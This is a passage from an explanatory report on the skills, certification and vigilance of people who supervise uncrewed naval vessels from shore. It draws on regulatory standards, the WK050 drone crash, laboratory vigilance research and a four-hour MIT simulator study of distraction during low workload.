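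Another part of the thesis lists behaviours that an assessor can observe in a control room, such as repeating messages back, monitoring how colleagues and the machine are performing, and stepping in to help. A supervisor could pass every written test on the software and still be poor at these. Lynch aimed to develop designs before the systems or their users exist, so the principles are informed predictions about future supervisors. Nobody has yet shown that they improve performance on a real watch.

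A thesis published by The Forge, an Australian military education site, examined the Australian navy's hydrographic branch, which surveys the seabed. It argued that the branch's specialists would change from mariners into technologists who supervise remote systems, plan missions, check the output of AI and maintain complicated software. It relied almost entirely on public documents, current to October 2025, and a comparison with the British and American navies, so it is better evidence of what navies intend than of the skills a supervisor needs.

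*Training and educational requirements of Australian future autonomous ship's operator*, a systematic literature review presented at an Australian defence symposium in 2021, sorted existing research into eight categories, such as collision avoidance and cyber security. It found plenty of research on the technology but a lack of research on educating the people who would operate it. When the Royal Australian Navy published its campaign plan, it was still working out how many qualified people it would need.

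### Old skills and new ones

Together, these studies and standards suggest seven groups of skills for a naval supervisor. None of the studies measured what is new, so that judgement is an inference from the tasks.

| Skill | What the supervisor uses it for | How new it is |
|---|---|---|
| Seamanship and collision rules | Judging traffic, weather and the vessel's manoeuvres | Old, but without the view, motion and sounds of a ship |
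| Mission planning | Setting the route, limits and fallback instructions | Old, but she must settle in advance what a crew could decide on the spot |
| Knowledge of how the autonomy fails | Recognising when the software has misjudged a situation | New |
| Data and network faults | Spotting stale or false data and changing channels | Mostly new |
| Repair | Diagnosing a fault and arranging or carrying out the repair | Old by hand, partly new at a distance |
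| Rules on the use of force | Staying within the commander's limits and knowing when to refer a decision | Old rules, applied with less direct evidence |
| Handover | Passing on both control and an understanding of the situation | Old between watches, new between control stations |

Seamanship changes more for a supervisor ashore than its place on the list suggests. An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll more heavily, hear the engine note change and look out of the window, while a supervisor ashore depends on sensors. The British competency tables therefore cover cameras, microphones and motion sensors, and how a control room limits a person's awareness. Lynch mentions a proposal to reproduce engine-room sounds for engineers ashore. But more sensor data isn't always better, because a vivid picture can distract a supervisor from a dull but more reliable display.

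A surprising share of the British syllabus covers the data link: 16 of the 46 items in the first four parts of the tables concern communications. Operators must consider weather, coverage and even political hazards when they forecast the connection, and stop the job if it needs more bandwidth than is safely available. Traditional watchkeeper training does little to prepare them for this.

These standards are more useful for listing skills than for proving that somebody has them. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets a minimum of 40 hours of teaching for the first course, which is less than an hour for each of those 46 items. The tables also let candidates demonstrate a skill by one or more of several methods, including examination, so a candidate could explain correctly when to intervene without ever having had to do it under time pressure.

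EMSA created separate modules for engineering, whereas the American rating combines operating and repairing in one trade. Knowing how to recognise a failing pump from its temperature and pressure is useful at any distance, but knowing how to replace it helps only when the supervisor can reach the vessel.

The civilian standards have no reason to cover the use of force, so navies will have to add it. On a naval patrol, the judgement that a boat is fishing may affect whether a commander treats it as a threat. The supervisor needs to report what the sensors show separately from the software's conclusions, and say how sure she is of each.

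Handover used to mean one officer briefing another on the same bridge, but a remote centre can also transfer a vessel to another console or building. Under the IMO's code, two places should never have control at the same time, and displays ashore and aboard should show which one has it. The incoming supervisor should also have enough time to become familiar with the vessel before she takes control, because a correct transfer doesn't guarantee that she understands the traffic.

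### The dispute over sea experience

People disagree about whether a supervisor must first have stood watch on a ship's bridge. An anonymous member of the Royal Navy argues against requiring this in *Is Autonomy the End of the Naval Warfare Officer*, an opinion piece on the British military website Wavell Room. The article begins with a teenage able seaman who uses cameras and radar to pilot a small boat from a converted shipping container. The writer argues that remote piloting now matters more than ship handling, and that a mechanic who can quickly rewire a payload may be worth more in the moment than an engineer managing a formal change process.

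This argument has some merit, since a small team with several boats on trailers has little use for an expert in commanding a frigate. But most of the article's examples involve people steering small craft by hand or trials of new equipment, which have little in common with supervising a medium vessel through merchant traffic for weeks. The writer also credits young sailors with instincts developed on PlayStations. Simulator experiments can test that claim, but the article includes no such test.

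The hydrographic thesis reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of work. It also warns that a navy that moves its training away from seamanship too early may have technologists but no autonomous systems for them to operate. Australia retired survey ships on which these specialists had worked, then cancelled the project that would have brought in autonomous replacements.

Regulators have mostly favoured seafaring qualifications for remote operators. The IMO's code says that these operators should meet at least the standards of STCW, its convention on seafarers' training, and have additional training in remote operations. But the same chapter says only that national authorities "may" consider STCW standards for these jobs. The Nautical Institute, the professional body for mariners, interprets this as the position for now in *Maritime Safety at the IMO*. The question could reopen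 before the code becomes binding, since the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

Britain's pilot scheme, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025), requires remote operators to hold both a mariner's certificate and a separate certificate in remote operation. The mariner's certificate can come from workboats, fishing vessels or merchant ships, and it also determines which vessels an operator may control and in which waters. The scheme covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage, so even operators of fairly small craft need sea qualifications. EMSA's *CMOROC Appendix F* likewise lists compulsory STCW certificates for operators in remote centres.

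These rules show what regulators consider prudent, but they aren't evidence that certificate holders supervise better. The argument for requiring a certificate is that other ships will expect an uncrewed vessel to behave like any other, and much of the decision in the override example is about traffic. But a full sea qualification takes a long time and includes skills that a supervisor ashore will rarely use, and requiring one shrinks the pool of recruits.

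Relying on the certificate has a further weakness. Britain will count remote watchkeeping towards renewing a mariner's certificate, and the IMO's code allows other countries to do the same. This makes it easier for trained mariners to work ashore. But a supervisor could keep renewing her certificate for many years after her last voyage, so it would not show whether she still had the judgement that came with sea experience.

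The disagreement is largely about whether people can learn to judge traffic without going to sea. If a simulator can teach this, years aboard ship are an expensive way to learn one part of the job. If that judgment depends on having felt how a ship responds in bad weather, people trained on a simulator will lack part of the skill, and this may not show until conditions are difficult. Researchers could test this by giving experienced watchkeepers and technically trained recruits the same software course, then the same encounters, and comparing their decisions. Until someone does, sea experience seems a sensible requirement for supervising larger vessels in busy waters, where a mistake endangers other people's ships. The case for requiring it is much weaker for a small boat that someone steers by hand on a closed range.

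### Skill fade and practice for rare failures

Bainbridge warned that skills fade without use. This applies to manual steering and to less visible skills, such as estimating a vessel's position after the link drops or working out which of two sensors is wrong.

Counting hours on watch is a poor way to safeguard a supervisor's skills. A British remote operator must serve at least 400 hours over at least 50 days in five years, and take a refresher course, to keep her certificate valid. The minimum averages 80 hours a year. If she is active for only half an hour in every four, as on the quiet watch, she will be busy for about ten of those 80 hours.

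A supervisor may not have to take over at all during her 400 hours. The US Navy's 2023 Pacific voyage averaged one takeover per vessel every 1,100 hours. If takeovers come at random at that rate, about seven in ten supervisors with one vessel each would complete their 400 hours without one. The ships presumably spent part of the voyage in port, so the rate under way was higher, but even at twice the rate, nearly half of the supervisors would never take over.

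A British military drone crashed when its crew faced a failure they had never practised. Lynch re-examined the official report on the loss of the aircraft, a Watchkeeper known as WK050, with four specialists who each had between 18 and 40 years of experience. During a crosswind landing at West Wales Airport, the automatic landing system failed to detect contact with the ground in the time allowed. As designed, it abandoned the landing and started to climb for another attempt.

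The crew missed the automatic abort, which the display showed but not prominently. Their camera faced backwards for landing and showed grass, so they thought the aircraft had come down beside the runway. The pilot ordered an abort himself and then cut the engine. The aircraft fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree. The crew had about six seconds between the system's failure to detect the ground and the decision to cut the engine.

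They had never seen an aircraft leave the runway, and their simulator couldn't combine that event with the landing system's time-out and a video picture. The simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one emergency can involve several alerts. But complete coverage is impractical anyway, because 760 faults can form more than 288,000 pairs.

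Instructors therefore have to choose failures that teach a method of diagnosing problems. For WK050, the method would be to check the aircraft's mode, height and rate of climb before trusting the camera. A vessel's supervisor could practise on many different faults, each time comparing the radar with the camera and checking the time of the last update.

The accident is better evidence for practising unfamiliar situations than for skill fade, because nobody had taught the pilots how to handle this failure. Other contributing factors included an unclear chain of command and having five people in a cabin where the pilots were used to three. Lynch acknowledges the risk of hindsight, and that ships are slower than aircraft and move in only two dimensions. A ship's supervisor will often have minutes to respond, rather than the seconds these pilots had, but she can misunderstand what the automation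 is doing in the same way.

Lynch also cites research on driving, railways and medicine that supports using simulators to prepare people for abnormal situations. Some of the benefit would probably carry over to ships, since the training in each case is meant to help people understand an unfamiliar system before it fails. How much is unknown, and Lynch recommends further research on simulator training for remote ship operators. Simulator training is among the main topics in the current revision of STCW, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*.

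Even in a realistic simulator, trainees expect something to fail. A twenty-minute exercise full of emergencies can test whether a supervisor knows the right response, but not whether she would notice the first sign of trouble after two uneventful hours. Some exercises should therefore last as long as a real watch, with a failure at an unpredictable moment and, on some days, no failure.

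## Laboratory experiments on loss of attention

Since the Second World War, psychologists have run long, mostly uneventful tests on much simpler equipment than a ship simulator. They have measured how soon people begin to miss rare events, what makes this worse and what restores their attention. Hardly any of these tests involved an uncrewed vessel, so the results need some interpretation before they can be applied to supervisors.

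### Mackworth's clock

British aircrew over the Bay of Biscay hunted German submarines by watching a radar screen for small blips. Although they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a study of tank crews that the US National Research Council published in the early 1990s.

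Mackworth replaced the radar with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and participants had to report each double jump. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, about 99 in every 100 movements needed no response.

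Mackworth published the results in 1948. In a two-hour session, detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Other researchers have since found a similar pattern in many tasks. According to the National Research Council's chapter, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. A supervisor who behaved like these participants would spend most of a four-hour watch at the lower level of accuracy.

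This curve describes groups better than individuals. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that one person's performance over time rarely follows it closely. The curve therefore can't predict when a particular supervisor will start to miss things.

Mackworth also tested the effect of rest. Some participants watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them, while others watched for a full hour without stopping. Those who had a break did as well after it as they had at the start. Both groups spent the same total time watching, so the difference in their performance came from how long they went without a break.

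In another two-hour session, participants also had to listen for a telephone. It rang once, after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but they improved sharply when the message came. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters told them to be especially alert then and to expect more signals, but this had no effect.

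*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) summarizes Mackworth's work as showing that interruptions and feedback can restore performance, but that urging people to be attentive does not. The telephone call both interrupted the watcher and urged attention, so that result alone can't separate the two effects. Still, Mackworth's results clearly supported shorter watches with breaks between them, and telling watchers how well they were doing.

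### Missing a signal or not reporting it

A watcher who reports fewer signals may be noticing fewer, or may have become less willing to report what she notices. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have used signal detection theory to distinguish between these two explanations.

The theory uses two proportions. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real signals that the watcher reports. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of ordinary events that she reports as signals. The theory assumes that every event gives her some evidence, which varies randomly but is higher on average for real signals. She reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

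Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between an observer's average internal response when a signal is present and her average response when it is absent, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold for reporting a signal, relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A higher *c* means she is more cautious about reporting.

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

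*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z* is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −2 for 2.3 per cent.

Suppose a watcher reports 84 per cent of the signals in her first half-hour and raises a false alarm on 2.3 per cent of ordinary events. Her *d′* is about 2.99 and her *c* about 0.50. Later she reports 70 per cent of the signals, and her false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent. Her *d′* is now about 2.85 and her *c* about 0.90.

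She has mainly become more cautious. The change in her caution alone would have lowered her hit rate to about 72 per cent, which is nearly the whole drop, while the change in her sensitivity alone would have lowered it to about 82 per cent. A better display would do little for this watcher. Making doubtful reports easy and free of blame would help more.

Early experiments disagreed about what changes during a watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers became more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a different clock test, found a loss of sensitivity. In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 newer applications of it, roughly half of them industrial. Klein and Feltmate recount that he found people consistently became more cautious over time. Sensitivity often didn't change,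 and where it fell significantly, the drop was about 20 per cent.

A third possibility is that the watcher sometimes stops looking. Suppose the same watcher, whose initial hit and false-alarm rates were 84 and 2.3 per cent, daydreams for a sixth of the time and reports nothing while she does. Her hit rate drops to 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate to about 1.9 per cent. The formulas then give a *d′* of about 2.60 and a *c* of about 0.77, so she seems both less sensitive and more cautious, even though neither her sensitivity nor her willingness to report changed while she was looking.

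Rare false alarms also make it hard to tell whether sensitivity has fallen. Suppose a watcher sees 1,000 ordinary events in each half of a test and raises one false alarm in each half. If her hits fall from 84 to 70 per cent, her measured *d′* falls from 4.08 to 3.61. But her sensitivity would not have changed if her true false-alarm rate had dropped to about one in 5,400, and 1,000 events are too few to measure a rate that low.

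Thomson and colleagues made this objection in 2016 and backed it with an experiment. Participants watched a stream of words and looked for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers mixed in the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers analysed only the targets and these lures, participants became more cautious over time but no less sensitive. When they included the other, easier words, the analysis showed a loss of sensitivity.

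Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument had theoretical and methodological faults. Klein and Feltmate agree that it left out large parts of the literature, and think it wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss in every kind of task. Newer methods estimate changes in sensitivity, caution and lapses together, by testing how people respond to signals of different strengths. The first such study found that sensitivity fell while caution and lapses increased. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies have reliably found only the increases in caution and lapses.

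The best current evidence is that watchers become more reluctant to report signals and sometimes stop paying attention. They may also become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, but this probably depends on the task.

### Which tasks make it worse

In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 that measured sensitivity. For each test condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, which is fairly large by the usual standards of psychology.

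The table, based on Klein and Feltmate's account, divides 136 of the study's 138 conditions by three features. The first is whether the watcher can compare things on the display with each other or has to compare them with a standard she remembers. The second is whether she looks for a change in a physical feature, such as brightness, or for a particular letter or number. The third is how fast events of any kind arrive. The number of conditions is in brackets.

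| Comparison | What changes | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the display | Physical feature | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| On the display | Letter or number | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| With memory | Physical feature | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| With memory | Letter or number | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Fast events nearly double the loss when people have to remember the normal brightness or loudness. Some other cells contain too few conditions to support a conclusion. All the figures may be too high, because many of these tests probably produced very few false alarms.

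In an experiment on the combined effect of event rate and memory, Raja Parasuraman played participants either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, while others had to notice when a repeated tone became slightly louder, which meant remembering its usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions. Sensitivity fell only among participants who both had to remember the loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

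To notice that a display has frozen, a supervisor must compare the current numbers with her memory of what they were a minute ago. Designers can remove the need for this by showing the age of the last update next to each value. Similarly, drawing the planned track beside the actual one lets her see a deviation directly.

Rare signals reduce detections too, largely by making people more reluctant to report them. Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a larger disc, depending on the condition. When signals were common, people reported more of them and raised more false alarms. Their ability to distinguish rows with a larger disc did not change over time, but they became more reluctant to report one, especially when signals were rare.

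Some of this caution may be sensible learning. People often begin a test expecting more signals than they get. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supported the idea that participants report too often at first and gradually bring their reports into line with the true number of signals. On a vessel, a watcher who has learned that nearly every odd reading is harmless will report fewer of them, and may fail to report one that matters.

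In several experiments described in the National Research Council's chapter, people who had practised with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals in the tests were rare. This is a reason to begin a course with exercises that include many system failures and leave the long, quiet ones until later.

Faint and brief signals are harder to detect, and performance on them is less stable. Making a signal last longer helps, up to about four seconds. In one experiment, researchers turned up the volume of all the sounds halfway through, and participants detected more signals for the rest of the session. People also do better with sounds than with visual signals in these tests, partly because they can't look away from a sound. Presenting a signal in both forms at once works better than either alone.

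The results for several displays are contradictory. When Jerison had people watch three displays at the same time, their performance declined from the very first signal. But Jack Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline with displays that had between 6 and 36 sources. Their report, *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, describes continuous watches of two and a half to three hours with letters and numbers as signals, much like those in a control room. Participants still missed a fair number of signals throughout, so a flat line in such a test may only mean that people were mediocre from beginning to end. (Simulators with several uncrewed vehicles test this more directly.)

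Practice may explain part of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they detected a signal almost automatically, and their performance then stayed stable. Performance declined only in tasks that still required deliberate effort. This supports giving each warning symbol the same fixed meaning on every console a supervisor uses.

### Why attention fails

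The oldest theory that researchers still debate is that keeping watch uses up mental resources faster than the mind can replace them. Joel Warm, a psychologist who studied vigilance for more than 50 years, was its leading advocate. The theory explains why performance usually declines more steeply on harder tasks and why losing a night's sleep makes the decline worse.

The theory also explains why such work is tiring. People generally rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning on NASA's Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. In one 40-minute test, participants' self-rated fatigue rose by 120 per cent. In a three-hour experiment, the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline rose both in people who only had to watch for brighter lights and in people who were busy with buttons, levers and pedals.

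The rival theory is that watchers have too little to do, so they get bored and carry out the task mindlessly or turn to their own thoughts. People report more unrelated thoughts as a test goes on, and they have sometimes performed better when researchers gave them a second task or made the first one more varied. That improvement is hard to explain if attention declines because people run out of resources.

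Both theories could be right at different levels of load. In an experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, people's performance declined when mental load was low or high, but not when it was moderate. If this result holds, control-room designers could aim for a moderate load. But the effect did not always appear when researchers looked for it again. Other research groups still need to confirm it, because members of the same group took part in both the original work and the later test.

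A third theory, by Thomson and colleagues, is that people's mental resources stay the same during a task, but they gradually lose control over how they use them. In this view, the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on a task takes control. In one study, people whose detection declined more also tended to lose more cognitive control, but the correlation was small. Another study found no loss of control over time. The theory is also vague about why control should weaken if resources do not.

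According to the opportunity-cost theory, attention declines because people continually weigh, mostly unconsciously, what they gain from a task against what they could be doing instead. Watching a screen on which nothing happens compares badly with almost any alternative. On this account, the watcher could still do the job, but it seems less worthwhile with each minute.

Sudden recoveries are the best test of these theories. Mackworth's participants improved as soon as the telephone message came, without any rest, and rewards have improved performance in other experiments. A message or a reward shouldn't restore attention that has been used up, so these results favour theories in which the ability is still there. But the improvement from rewards was brief, which is hard to explain with the opportunity-cost theory unless the reward soon lost its appeal.

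Brain cells called astrocytes store a limited supply of glycogen, a form of sugar. One proposal is that the brain may draw on this supply for a short burst when a task seems worth it. This would explain a brief recovery in performance, and might also explain why low blood sugar has had no effect in some attention tests. But nobody has shown that glycogen causes the rise and fall in performance.

Brain scans also haven't settled why attention declines. In one study, blood flow in frontal and parietal regions fell between the start and end of a task, and people with a larger fall tended to show a larger decline in performance. These regions might have been short of resources, or they might have needed less blood because people had stopped trying.

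Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory will explain every case of lost attention, and the evidence supports them. Someone who scans a fast camera feed for faint objects may well become exhausted. A supervisor on a quiet watch has few events to judge, so boredom and the low value of another look seem more likely causes. More staff would help both, but more interesting work would help only the supervisor.

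### Laboratory tests of remedies

Of the remedies for loss of attention, rest has the strongest support. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and much shorter pauses can help too. In one experiment, participants watched a clock like Mackworth's for double jumps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, they detected fewer double jumps over time and took longer to respond to the lights. A 30-second pause every five minutes made both declines much smaller. In a different test, an interruption after 40 minutes made people faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

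Pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes take up about a tenth of the time. This is a modest loss of watch time if someone else, or a reliable alarm, can cover the vessel. Without cover, the pauses add gaps in supervision, and an emergency could start during one of them.

Switching briefly to another task may work as well as resting. In 2011 Ariga and Lleras reported that brief, rare mental breaks could prevent the decline. They argued that a goal fades when people hold it continuously, and that dropping it and picking it up again restores it. On the quiet watch, the hourly log could provide such a break if it made the supervisor think about something different, but copying down numbers she is already watching probably wouldn't.

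Warnings about when to expect a signal have limited promise. The aircraft in Mackworth's danger zone made no difference to detection. People respond faster and more accurately when signals come at regular intervals, but failures at sea are irregular. A warning can help only if it gives real information, such as a forecast that the satellite link will weaken at a certain time.

Feedback reduced or eliminated the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but in a more recent experiment, visual feedback slowed people's responses (*Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*). They may have been taking more care, or the feedback may have distracted them. Either way, a supervisor in a fast encounter would have less time left to act.

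Feedback is also difficult to give on a real watch, because nobody knows which signals the supervisor missed. A control centre could insert artificial contacts and tell her afterwards how many of them she found. The extra contacts would make signals more frequent, which should itself increase detections. But the centre would have to make sure that artificial contacts never hid real ones, and that supervisors didn't dismiss real ships as tests.

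Researchers have tried several ways of stimulating the watcher directly. In one study, moderate exercise reduced the decline in detection, but in another, only light exercise improved overall detection. Caffeine made people respond faster. Brief whiffs of peppermint helped people detect a larger share of signals, but they found the work just as demanding and stressful. A navy that measured only detections could therefore miss that a remedy had not made the work less demanding or stressful.

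### The dispute over real work

Some researchers think that laboratory experiments partly cause the loss of attention they measure. Robert Mackie observed that people who monitor for a living often get breaks that laboratory participants don't. Peter Hancock goes further and calls the decline in attention iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters impose a dull monitoring task on people who have no control over it, and then measure the predictable decline.

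The objection that these experiments differ from real supervision has some force. Participants usually watch a display they didn't choose, for signals that mean nothing to them, and missing one has no consequences for them. A supervisor on a quiet watch can change the route, call a colleague or look more closely at a contact, and she knows that another crew's safety may depend on her. When researchers studied people reading mammograms for signs of cancer, the readers' sensitivity did not fall with time.

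In 1996, before Hancock's 2013 criticism, Warm and his colleagues argued that automation creates the same conditions at work as in the laboratory. They reasoned that a person who once controlled a system now mostly watches it, which makes losses of vigilance more likely however good the display is. This weakens Hancock's claim that the vigil is artificial, since navies now impose vigils too. But it doesn't establish that the loss at work will be as large as in the laboratory.

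Evidence from tests more realistic than Mackworth's partly supports Warm's side. The National Research Council's chapter describes soldiers who stood three hours of simulated sentry duty, watching for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops and firing a simulated rifle at them. They became slower to detect targets, and their mood changed from vigour to fatigue. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time. However, the participants in these tests still knew that they were in a study.

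The wartime radar observers missed submarines on real patrols, despite good training and strong motivation. But their flights were also long and tiring, so Mackworth needed a laboratory to isolate how much time on task alone contributed to such misses.

A recent study of train drivers shows how difficult it is to check laboratory findings in the field. For *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues tested 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real railway. Each drove, did a demanding memory task for an hour, and then drove again. In both settings, the drivers' heart rhythms and breathing changed as the researchers had expected from fatigue, but brain activity, blinking and behaviour, which earlier research had linked to fatigue, showed no clear pattern.

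The groups were small, and an hour of hard memory work isn't the same as an hour of quiet watching, so the result doesn't show that drivers stay alert on a dull line. It does suggest that a navy shouldn't buy a device to detect tired supervisors just because it worked in a laboratory.

For a naval supervisor, it also matters how long a signal lasts. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, but Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when the signal stays in view. A merchant ship remains on the radar for many minutes, so an inattentive supervisor will probably notice it eventually, but late. In the encounter that left 12 minutes to act, a five-minute delay would still have been serious. The laboratory results are a better guide to how supervisors detect things that appear only briefly, such as a periscope or a swimmer in one camera frame.

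Laboratory experiments need more signals than a real watch provides. To distinguish a hit rate of 84 per cent from one of 70 per cent with reasonable confidence, researchers need about 140 signals early in the watch and another 140 late in it. Mackworth's clock could produce that many with about a dozen participants. If a supervisor's four-hour watch contained one real signal in each half, the same comparison would take about 140 watches, or 560 hours.

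## Simulator experiments with supervisors of uncrewed vehicles

Simulators of uncrewed vehicles come closer to a supervisor's work than a clock test does. Participants can change a route, ask for more information or leave the software alone, and researchers can see what they do with hours of spare time. Gao's *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* notes that a supervisor may have very little to do but must still be present because regulations require it or because the automation has limits. Most of the simulated vehicles have been aircraft and most participants students, but one experiment included a surface vessel and lasted as long as a naval watch.

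### Four hours at MIT

Hart tested 39 people at MIT, with funding from the Office of Naval Research. Software failures spoiled the data from nine, leaving 11 women and 19 men aged 19 to 32. About 43 per cent of the participants had military experience.

Each participant supervised a surface vessel that moved along a river, two unarmed aircraft and an armed one. The vehicles searched for hidden targets and followed the ones they found, while an automated planner assigned their tasks. Participants could add places to search, but couldn't steer a vehicle or choose which one did a task. They classified each target as hostile, unknown or friendly, answered typed questions from a command centre and approved every weapon launch.

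Hart deliberately made the mission slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and participants had only four targets to find in four hours. The simulation released one at the start of each hour, so nobody could finish early. The planner prompted participants to review its schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

The participants worked three to a room, each on a separate mission. They had a second screen with internet access, and could read, eat, use their phones and talk to each other. Everyone received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. A camera filmed them throughout.

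### Making work

Hart expected the three groups to be busy for about 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the session. The required work took only 2.4 per cent of the time in the group with the most frequent prompts and 1.6 per cent in the group with the least frequent. But participants were busy for an average of 11.4 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

In a four-hour session, that is about 27 minutes of activity, of which the mission required less than five. Participants gave themselves the rest. On average, they made 190 more schedule reviews than the planner prompted, or about one every 75 seconds, and added 180 search tasks that nobody had requested. There were signs of this in an earlier experiment on the same simulator. When the planner prompted a review every two minutes, participants who usually followed its prompts reviewed the schedule more often than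 that.

Busier participants were quicker to find targets and to destroy hostile ones. But their vehicles spent less time following the targets they had found, probably because frequent changes to the schedule interrupted the planner. For each additional percentage point of utilization, the share of time that vehicles kept track of their targets was about 0.6 points lower. Busier participants also gave less accurate answers to the command centre's questions, such as how many targets they had found.

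These are correlations, so the extra work may not have caused any of the differences. They are still a reason to be careful about the common suggestion to give bored supervisors more to do. A supervisor who redraws a good route to keep busy may make the vessel's movements worse and learn nothing new about the traffic. Checking the radar against the camera every half-hour would also keep her busy, but would not disturb the vessel.

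### What the cameras recorded

Hart sorted every moment of the videos into three states. Directed attention meant looking at the mission display and doing nothing else. Divided attention meant looking at it while eating, stretching, talking or playing a game on the same screen. Any time spent looking away from it counted as distraction. Three people coded five of the 30 videos separately and agreed completely.

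On average, participants spent 34 per cent of the session in directed attention, 22 per cent in divided attention and 44 per cent distracted. Individual participants were distracted for between 7 and 79 per cent of the session. Reading, homework, email and phones took up far more of the distracted time than conversation, food or sleep, though one participant slept for nearly half an hour.

The thesis abstract says that people were distracted for the majority of the time, but 44 per cent is less than a majority, though it is the largest of the three shares. The abstract of *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) more accurately says almost half.

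This article and the thesis probably describe the same experiment, so it would be wrong to count them as independent confirmations of each other. Both report a four-hour session with several simulated vehicles, prompts every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and a second-best performer who kept switching attention. Some details differ. According to the article's abstract, four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, whereas the thesis shows three. The researchers may have revised the coding or the scores in between.

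Hart also compared directed attention in each of the four hours. Each hour's difference from the overall average implies that participants gave the display their full attention for about 46 per cent of the first hour (28 minutes), 34 per cent of the second, 27 per cent of the third (16 minutes) and 29 per cent of the fourth. The small rise in the fourth hour could easily be due to chance.

Hart calls this a loss of vigilance, but the cameras recorded only where people looked, so someone who stared at the display while thinking about something else would have counted as attentive. The decline was also much slower than in laboratory tests, where most of it usually happens within half an hour. These participants were increasingly choosing to do something else, which fits the idea that people see less point in checking a quiet display as time passes.

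It is less clear whether participants also became slower to respond. Mastracchio and colleagues write in their abstract that reaction times to events "generally decreased" over the four hours. Taken literally, this means that participants responded faster, even though they looked at the display less. Practice could explain this, and an audible tone drew attention to each message from the command centre. But the same sentence says that directed attention also decreased, so readers could easily take it to mean that responses got worse. The thesis averages reaction times over the whole session, so it doesn't show how they changed.

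Other simulations have found that people get slower over time when they have to find problems themselves. Hart describes two studies of simulated air traffic monitoring in which, over two hours, people became slower to detect conflicts between aircraft and missed more of them. A supervisor could likewise remain quick to answer alarms while becoming slower to notice a problem that sets off no alarm.

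### Did low workload make people worse?

According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse at either extreme. Later writers applied the law to workload and predicted that having too little to do would be as harmful as having too much. Hart wanted to test this prediction for low workload.

The experiment could not do this as Hart had planned, because all three groups made themselves about equally busy. Hart acknowledges that the results neither confirmed nor contradicted the curve. Hart then compares them with the earlier experiment, in which participants were busy 30 to 70 per cent of the time, and concludes that the law "does not hold true for low workload".

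Results varied widely under low workload. More than a third of the participants in the low-workload experiment destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed none in four hours. In the busier experiment, nobody destroyed all five targets, but everyone destroyed at least one.

The comparison is also unfair because the busier sessions lasted only ten minutes. The scores depend partly on the fraction of the available time that passed before a participant found or destroyed a target. Someone who took 24 minutes to find a target available for four hours would get the same time ratio as someone who took one minute in a ten-minute session. A delay that barely affects the score in this experiment could therefore be far too long for a vessel about to meet a merchant ship.

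Nevertheless, the results show that many people can manage a very quiet mission well. The wide spread in performance is a bigger concern for a navy than the average, because a vessel's safety depends on whoever is on watch, and that person may perform like the five participants who destroyed no hostile targets.

More directed attention went with better combined performance in finding and destroying targets, but the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. After Hart controlled for utilization, directed attention predicted only how well the vehicles kept track of their targets. Hart tested many such relationships with at most 30 people, so some of the significant ones probably arose by chance.

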